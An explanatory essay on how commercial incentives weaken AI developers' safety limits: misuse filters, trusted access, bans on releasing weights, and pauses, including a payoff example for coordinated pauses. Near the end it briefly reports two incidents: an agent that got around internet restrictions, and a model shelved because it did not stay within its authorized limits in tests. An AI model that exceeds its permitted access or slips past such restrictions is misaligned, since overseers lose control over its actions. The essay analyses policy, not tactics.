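Few paying customers want help building a weapon or breaking into a stranger's computer, so on this argument there should be little commercial pressure to make such functions public. Most of the pressure should come from customers whose harmless requests the filters refuse. So far developers have kept and even strengthened these limits. Anthropic's prospectus describes guardrails and trusted-access programs to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

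Computer security is an exception, because companies will pay for a model that finds weaknesses in their own systems, and the same model can find weaknesses in other people's. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is preparing models for the cybersecurity market. According to Mint, Brockman told employees in a December memo that putting revenue first would sometimes mean building for customers who can pay before making a capability available to everyone.

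A company that earns money from each approved user has a reason to approve more. The restriction could therefore weaken without anyone repealing it, as the list of trusted customers grows and the checks become routine. This is less likely for Mythos 5, because Anthropic consults the government about adding partners.

### Release of weights

Commercial demand creates pressure to keep closed weights secret and pressure against any ban on publishing open ones. This argument implies that such a ban would last only if other countries adopted it too, since buyers could otherwise download a Chinese model. The United States has not tested this, because the control on weights that it removed in November 2026 exempted published models.

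However, opposition to such a ban is growing quickly. If Vercel's customers are typical, a ban would have affected the suppliers of about an eighth of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Users could keep the models they had already downloaded, so they would feel the loss only as those models fell behind. That might make a ban easier to impose than the order that withdrew Anthropic's models overnight, but it would also delay any benefit.

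### The pace of development

The argument is most convincing about restrictions on pace. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. A company that stopped releasing new models would gradually lose customers to competitors that continued.

Suppose two developers each earn $100 billion a year if both keep releasing models, and $90 billion if both pause. If only one pauses, it earns $50 billion and its competitor earns $130 billion. Pausing costs a company $50 billion if it acts alone, but only $10 billion if both pause. Once both have agreed to pause, however, either can gain $40 billion by secretly continuing. These invented figures show why a company might sincerely ask for an industry-wide slowdown but refuse to slow down alone, and why such an agreement would need inspectors, like the embedded evaluators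 that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.

Anthropic's shareholders could not easily force it to continue. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, while an independent trust can elect most of the board. The company's legal duties include the public benefit as well as profit. But voting control doesn't remove the competition or the $895 billion in commitments. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious developers. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to competitors unless it can use its AI to improve its AI.

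An American slowdown also would not bind the Chinese developer Moonshot. If open models are about four months behind the frontier, a pause longer than that could erase the American lead. The lead might last somewhat longer, because any Chinese developers that rely on distillation would have fewer new American models to copy.

Developers have so far paused only parts of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. After an agent got around internet restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

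By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, and the company's revenue was nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, largely because customers were unimpressed with the new model. In a memo to employees, Brockman made revenue the company's most important business measure, but he also wrote that OpenAI should resist commercial pressures that got in the way of its mission.
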